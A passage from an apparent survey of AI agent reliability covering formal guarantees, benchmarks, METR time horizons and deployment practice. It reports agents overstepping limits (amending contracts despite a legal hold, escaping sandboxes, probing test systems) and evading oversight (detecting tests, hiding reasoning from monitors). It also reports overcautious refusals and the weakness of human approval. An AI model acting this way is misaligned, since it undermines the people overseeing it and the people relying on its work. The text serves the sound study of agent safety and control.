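Garby and colleagues supplied the kind of proof that CaMeL lacks. Their theorem states, roughly, that changing the secret inputs can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. A similar result covers untrusted inputs. The theorem applies to any agent written in their language, including agents that write and run their own code, and a computer has checked the proof. It covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, rather than a separate description that might not match the running software. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success rate. Garby and colleagues' agent, with protection always on, roughly matched CaMeL with its checks off. Two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded, and the theorem, which is about data flow, doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

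### Promises that depend on one another

A production agent has several protections, and each relies on others. The refund cap, for example, relies on the payment service to report amounts correctly. Engineers describe such dependence with assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees something as long as a stated assumption holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three contracts in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring them water if they need it.

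| Layer | Assumes | Promises | Illustrative chance that the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms and breaks no policy | 0.95 |
| Operational | The plan is acceptable | The robot acts only in conditions approved for it | 0.90 |
| Functional | Conditions are within the approved range | The robot hits nobody and limits its force | 0.92 |

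The user layer checks the plan before the robot senses its surroundings. The operational layer then finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and drops that visit. The functional layer runs while the robot is moving and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

The simplest way to combine the figures is to add up the chances of failure, which come to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23. The chance that at least one layer fails can't be higher than this sum, so all three promises hold with probability at least 0.77, however the failures are related. An exact figure needs conditional probabilities:

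P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers do better on what remains. With 0.94 and 0.96 for the two later factors, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the method. They are too low for a shop, because at 0.857 the refund agent would break some promise on about 1,400 of its 10,000 daily requests.

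For the layers' failure rates to add up to 1 in 10,000, each layer could fail on only about 1 request in 30,000, and showing that takes about 90,000 trials per layer without a failure. Proofs are most useful here because a layer whose code provably meets its specification adds nothing to the total while its assumptions hold. The layers that can only be tested can then have higher failure rates.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are the minimum, because the facts each one needs become available at different times. For example, the caregiver's request alone isn't enough to check whether Room 15 is open. The point about timing is sound, but the argument that all three layers are necessary is weaker. They count a single component that makes the three checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, which makes a counterexample almost impossible. It's also unclear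 how much the third layer adds for software that moves no physical object. In the refund agent, its nearest equivalent is probably the payment code that prevents double payments.

The problems they leave open are more serious. The estimates are hard to obtain because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones. The margins of error also grow as layers are combined. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can defeat them all at once. The simple sum is still valid then, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

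Conditions also drift, and under an ordinary contract a broken assumption cancels the promise completely. Bensalem and colleagues want the promise to weaken gradually instead, but that requires measuring how far the agent's behaviour has strayed, and nobody has a good measure for plans expressed in language. Finally, their design covers only a single agent. When agents exchange messages, one can mislead another without anyone giving an openly malicious instruction.

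### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious version of this programme. It argues that tests alone can't justify relying on AI in safety-critical roles, and that each such system should have a quantitative safety guarantee. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

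The refund cap is a small example. Its specification is one line long, and its world model covers little more than the payment code. Dalrymple and colleagues also have much larger systems in mind, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and climate management. For these, a rule about the AI's outputs is too weak, because people care about the consequences. The rule "never give harmful medical advice", for example, is about what happens to patients afterwards.

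The obvious objection is that both descriptions will be incomplete. The world may be too complicated to model accurately, and nobody has a precise definition of harm. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't help with this, since a flawless proof about the wrong model guarantees nothing about patients. A specification that uses a measurable stand-in for harm may also fail once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

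Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this objection in several ways. The world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n steps, a property proved within it holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ten steps and ε of 0.001, that is about 99%. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, so it's better to write them down where others can challenge them.

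This last reply is persuasive as a comparison with testing, which also assumes that future customers will resemble today's. But it doesn't show that the guarantees would be strong enough to rely on, because somebody still has to estimate ε from evidence, which brings back the problem of how many clean trials are enough. The argument from capable AI is less convincing, because a system might plan well using a model of the world that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable.

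Dalrymple and colleagues get around this by letting the world model include everything people might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. The refund cap, for example, holds whatever customers do. The method suits limits on money, access or speed, but it suits medical advice much less well. Almost any advice could hurt somebody who misunderstands it, so a system that had to rule out such harm couldn't give any. They suggest starting with narrow products, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. For general-purpose agents, the programme remains a research goal.

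### Harm within the rules, and faults in the enforcer

An agent can do a lot of damage without breaking a rule. With a cap of $20,000 a day, the shop could still lose $7.3 million a year to customers who never send their goods back. If an agent's sandbox allows email, an attacker can still get data out in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, attackers who couldn't add steps to a plan could still mislead the agent into taking a harmful branch already in the plan.

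Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if they look carefully. If the checker refers 5% of refunds, staff have 500 to review every day. Costa et al. and Odersky et al. both warn that people who face constant approval requests stop paying attention to them.

The enforcing software can also be wrong. TACIT's guarantee relies on the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the system that runs the code. If the agent starts an outside program, the guarantee doesn't cover what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox, though agents escaped from supposedly isolated test environments in 2026. A mistake in the rules can do as much harm as a bug. If a programmer marks the "reason for return" box as trusted data, the thief's instructions reach the planning model even though every theorem about the tracking software remains true.

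## Experiments that measure reliability apart from capability

Fixed limits cap the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine how it behaves within them. The refund agent could stay under every spending cap and still refuse a refund on Monday that it would have granted on Tuesday. Finding out how often that happens requires running the agent many times and comparing the runs. Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and tried to score reliability separately from success rate.

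### Twelve metrics

They began with how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way when run again under the same conditions. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Predictability means signalling when failure is likely. Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. Each of the twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

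| Dimension | Metric | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | How similar the types of action are from run to run |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected tool errors, divided by the normal rate |
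| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | The same ratio after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How well stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
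| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of runs with a violation |

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the proportion of its runs at a task that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a task a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures only whether the outcomes match. Four successes in five give 0.6², or 0.36, so a single failure in five runs lowers the task's score by almost two thirds. One success in two runs gives 0.

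The metric therefore distinguishes between two agents that both average 90%. An agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores 1, while one that has a 10% chance of failing each run of every task scores 0.64. Using only five runs per task biases the estimate slightly upward. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0 but would average 0.2, because chance alone produces some four-to-one and five-to-nothing splits.

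Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, is easy to confuse with discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one agent gets 70% of requests right and reports 70% confidence on all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which requests to check. A second agent, equally accurate, reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is worse, because its 95% answers are always right and its 30% answers always wrong, but a manager could catch every error by sending the low-confidence requests to staff. The Brier score reflects both properties. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it is 0.79 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second.

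### Results for 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser's team excluded the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats and tool names. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence.

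Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and offer fewer ways to fail.

Consistency remained low in every model, including the newest, so agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different sequence. The sequence matters if, for example, a shop's auditors want to see that the agent verified each customer before opening an order. Costs also varied a lot between runs, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt the same task.

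Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, though the injected changes were only a sample of what happens in live use. They had more trouble with reworded requests. An agent that can recover from a failed database call may still have trouble when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is a serious weakness in a public-facing agent, because customers word their requests however they like. The latest models were modestly better.

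Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. On open-ended work, an agent's confidence may therefore roughly match its accuracy on average but not indicate which answers need checking.

A language model assessed safety on τ-bench by checking the transcripts for four kinds of violation: changing records without authority, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting a customer get around the policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in every model, which is discouraging for a refund agent, but ordinary payment code can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the refund with the price on the order.

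The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results are good evidence that two years of rapid progress did little to improve consistency, but weaker evidence about the agents a company would choose at the end of 2026.

### Why safety has a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and leave safety out. Their safety score is

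safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of violations),

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs scores 0.99. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, those violations would lower the total by only 0.0025, which nobody would notice among the ordinary variation between runs. At 10,000 requests a day, they would amount to 100 serious incidents. The team therefore treats safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in it.

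But the separate score is still an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs also scores 0.99, and most shops would much prefer it to the one with 100 serious incidents a day. A shop should count high-severity violations separately. This experiment is too small to measure rare ones, since it ran 26 tasks five times each, for only 130 runs.

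### Task success and unsafe actions in CLAWSBENCH

CLAWSBENCH, published in April 2026, has 20 ordinary office tasks and 24 safety tasks, all set in five simulated services. A program grades each run by comparing the databases before and after, so the grade doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. On the safety tasks, an irreversible harmful action earns a negative score, doing nothing earns 0, and completing the task safely earns up to 1. The scoring therefore distinguishes agents that avoid harm by being careful from those that avoid it by doing nothing.

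Li and colleagues tested six models in four scaffolds. They also varied whether the scaffold included reference files explaining how to use each service, and whether it included ten standing rules, five of them about safety. This gave 33 combinations and 7,224 runs. The table shows the results with both the files and the rules for OpenClaw, the only scaffold they used with all six models.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety runs with an unsafe action | Safety runs completed safely |
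|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Task success reached 64% across all the fully equipped scaffolds. Li's team concludes that capability and safety do not vary together. In the table, the correlation between task success and unsafe actions is close to zero, but it rises to about 0.9 when Flash-Lite, the weakest model, is left out. Among the remaining models, then, the more capable ones tended to act unsafely more often. A result that depends so heavily on one model can't settle the question either way. None of the differences among the top five remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The data don't support the hope that a stronger model will automatically be safer,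 but they also don't show that capability and safety are unrelated.

A low rate of unsafe actions can also result from inability or refusal. Without the two additions, agents in OpenClaw acted unsafely in at most 4% of safety runs, but they completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, so they were harmless mainly because they could do so little. GPT-5.4's rate of 7% partly reflects refusals. In 39 runs, it stopped work after the simulated service displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", though it continued working after the same warning in a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex.

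The scaffold also affected safety in other ways. Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 23% of safety runs in OpenClaw and 33% in Google's own scaffold, Gemini CLI. Where the experiment could separate the two additions, the reference files raised the unsafe rate, presumably by enabling agents to do more, and the standing rules lowered it. The rules could also backfire. In one task, a legal document prohibited amending any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, recognised this as a legal obstacle, but then classed it as the kind of planted instruction that its rules required it to reject, and changed all five contracts.

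These differences weaken the results for the 15 models, because that study used only one scaffold per benchmark. Its scores may not apply to a team that builds its own scaffold.

Errors in the tests also distort the scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the 26 sound airline tasks than on all 50. Where the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and right had looked overconfident. Their safety results also rely on a language model as judge, which may miss violations or flag ones that did not occur. CLAWSBENCH avoids using a model as judge, but its safety tasks are meant to provoke violations, so the rates in ordinary office work could be lower. Li's team also refined the standing rules using mostly the same tasks, so success on unfamiliar tasks could be lower.

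### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Reliability also depends on how hard the task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the two together, mainly on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. Both are measured in human time, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

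In 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the tasks by more than four-fifths.

The curve makes it possible to see what stricter requirements would do. In its usual form, the success rate on a task that takes a person time t is

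P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures give b as about 0.81. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, and at 99.9% it is less than two seconds. These are extrapolations and may be badly wrong. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The refund agent needs success rates above 99%, so it falls in the part of the curve with the least data.

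Even the 80% horizon is hard to estimate precisely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in that range, so a small change in the measured success rate can change the horizon a lot.

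METR's latest update, from November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but it is probably 50%, the level METR usually emphasises. Recent figures for an 80% success rate are harder to find. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-generated article and a much weaker source than METR's own measurements, puts Claude Mythos at 3 to 4 hours in May 2026.

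The longest horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test suite. The November update added much longer tasks, but the human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the speed of improvement is much better established than any particular horizon.

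### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Such rapid improvement suggests an objection to measuring reliability at all. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence in every answer. If models are approaching that point, developers could work on capability alone, and reliability would follow.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making the benchmarks harder. When accuracy is imperfect, it doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or at random.

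The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because accuracy starts to constrain consistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy this minimum is only 0.04, so consistency can be almost anything. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. METR's data also suggest that reliability on a given task rises with capability. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about five and a half times its 80% horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. If that ratio stayed the same and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best agents would go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in about nine months.

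But a shop can't wait for perfect accuracy, and at 95% the refund agent still fails 500 customers a day. An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do reliably. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded about 50% of the time on average. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who could recognise the first third in advance would have a very dependable agent for those tasks.

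Progress has also been faster where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR's November tests required models to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capability. Accuracy on this kind of work is still far from perfect, so equally accurate models could still differ considerably in reliability.

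Not every use needs every kind of reliability. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it gave the same ideas each time, and the refund agent's customers don't care in what order it looks things up. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for each use before moving an agent from a pilot to production, and set stricter ones for agents that act without human review. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, so passing should be required for release but should not be enough on its own.

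### Agents that suspect a test

These experiments all assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in live use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can make that assumption false. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect. A model can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

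Simulated offices and shops contain many such clues. In CLAWSBENCH, all six models probed the system running the test, for example by listing its settings or trying to open its databases. The simulation also produced the "Authentication is disabled" warning that stopped GPT-5.4. Whether or not the model took the warning as a sign of a test, it changed the model's measured safety, and an agent in a real office might never see such a message.

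The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored.

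An agent that suspects, or even believes, that it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but the possibility that it will weakens a statistical bound on its error rate. Suppose the refund agent completes 30,000 test requests without a harmful error, enough to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 1,200 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If live requests never arouse suspicion, those 1,200 are the only relevant trials, and they support a bound of only 1 in 400. If half of live requests also aroused suspicion, the bound would be 1 in 800. The bound depends on how much more often the agent is suspicious in tests than in use, so a team needs to measure suspicion in both.

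That measurement is getting harder, because it usually relies on what the model writes. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model that can do that much reasoning unwritten could presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

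One of AISI's experiments shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. That 16% may be a fair estimate for similar requests in real use if the model refused on principle, but the real figure could be closer to 45% if it refused because it suspected a test.

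An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of its reliability much more than evidence of its capability. A clean record may mean only that the agent behaved well while it thought somebody was watching, whereas a single success shows that it can do the task, whatever it believed at the time. An agent could also behave worse in tests, if it thinks they are a game and is more reckless than it would be with real customers. More realistic tests, including ones built from past failures, should narrow the gap between test and live behaviour. A team can check for a gap by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its live records. A marked difference on similar requests would be a reason to distrust the test results, even if the agent never mentioned a test.

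## Surveys and usage data from teams that run agents

Many companies were using agents by 2025, even though in tests the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. To study how these companies managed, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 described an agent in production or a pilot. Among the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scalability. Most teams restricted what their agents could do and had people check the results, but had not solved the problem.

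### Short runs and fixed workflows

Every survey question was optional, so most of the percentages rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Practice among deployed agents | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People evaluate the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model evaluates the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
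| Fixed rules evaluate the output | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Employees are the main users | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Fixed workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| No formal benchmark | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |

In a fixed workflow, engineers set the order of the stages in advance, and the model decides how to complete each one. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automated checks on the resulting code.

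The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring, and live comparisons between versions of the agent. Some teams in regulated fields had little choice, because they had no public data to build a test set from and experts needed months to collect and label their own. Feedback could also be slow. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only when they led to financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. Coding teams could check their agents' work more easily by compiling the code and running its tests.

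These percentages are rough. The 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods were not a random sample, since Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks, an online course and events for agent builders. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents described their own systems, and nobody audited the answers. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

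An appendix gives step counts for 89 systems at every stage of development, including prototypes and research systems. Compared with the deployed agents alone, this larger group more often ran for tens of steps or had no explicit limit. The 60 deployed agents make up two thirds of the larger group, so the gap between them and the other 29 systems is about three times the gap between the two published distributions. Pan and colleagues infer that teams experiment with long runs and then shorten them for release. That is plausible, but the survey did not follow individual systems over time, so teams may instead have abandoned many of the long-running prototypes.

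### Limits on what agents could reach

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's online services. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of the engineer's time, but the agent can't take the service down.

Three teams used sandboxes or simulations. In one case, a code-migration agent changes and tests a copy of the software, and its changes enter the real code only after passing automated checks. Another team built a wrapper interface, a layer of simplified commands, and let its agent reach the production system only through it. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

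Agents that dealt with outside customers usually had tighter workflows. Teams restricted them to specific document collections, set the order of their actions in advance and required a person's approval at critical steps.

The interviewed teams prioritized output quality over security, and they often relied on these same restrictions for security. Read-only access stops an agent from changing records but not from disclosing them. About 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, based on fewer than 30 answers. A planted instruction could mislead one of these agents into putting a patient's details in any message it was able to send. One team handling medical records protected privacy through a contract that barred the model's provider from training on them, but this does not reduce the risk of an agent disclosing them.

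The study shows which arrangements companies were willing to adopt, but it can't show that they were enough to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments and did not measure how often the agents caused harm. A team that had shut its agent down after a leak would probably not appear among the 86. Even if no team had reported harm, the result would be hard to interpret, because many of the agents served only a few hundred people.

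### Longer runs and automatic approval in 2026

The ten-step limit has two possible explanations. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to weak models. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues tested models as support agents for a simulated retailer of computer parts, and the best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of 150 tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that frequent human involvement may instead persist as a deliberate design choice. If weak models were the main reason, teams should have allowed longer runs as models improved.

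Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

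Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

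Users' reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action does not appear among the common reasons, so an interruption does not necessarily mean the user was watching for one.

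Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this measures difficulty, not how long the model runs. A 50% chance of success is also a poor reason for a company to let an agent run unattended.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026 and estimates how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users request. The monthly share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier made the estimates, which cover all requested tasks, whether or not Codex completed them.

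OpenAI's staff use agents much more heavily than outside users do. In June 2026, the median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day, while employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day by using several agents at once. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point in a week, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since its staff know the models well and face no limits on use.

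Both companies have also reduced the number of decisions that reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, the mode changes who reviews a request but gives the agent no new permissions.

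In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions before the change began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. For these users, automatic review may mean more supervision than before.

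Practice has loosened in coding, mainly because people approve fewer individual actions. It is less clear whether the same has happened in insurance or customer service. Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but this is an upper bound because the model classifying them misclassified some calls as having human involvement. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones.

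Only 0.8% of those calls appeared irreversible. That average is reassuring for a coding assistant, but the refund agent's share may be much higher. It makes about ten calls to complete a refund, including a payment and a confirmation email, and one or two of them may be impossible to undo.

Developers outside established companies may be less cautious. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were for use in unconstrained environments. Downloads don't show how people use the tools, but a survey of companies with engineers and legal departments would miss many of these users.

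### Whether people catch dangerous actions

Human approval protects a system only if the person would refuse a bad action. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many click through without reading. The approval rate doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. For the same reason, a 99% approval rate doesn't show that OpenAI's automatic reviewer is too lenient. Judging a reviewer requires planting bad actions on purpose and measuring the share that the reviewer stops.

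In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that it was a study but not what it measured. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

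Using both the automatic check and the testers would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, since the code wasn't theirs and approving the command did no damage. An engineer responsible for a live database might read commands more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers get more work out of agents that don't stop to ask. Its data from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious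 harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a language model graded the harm.

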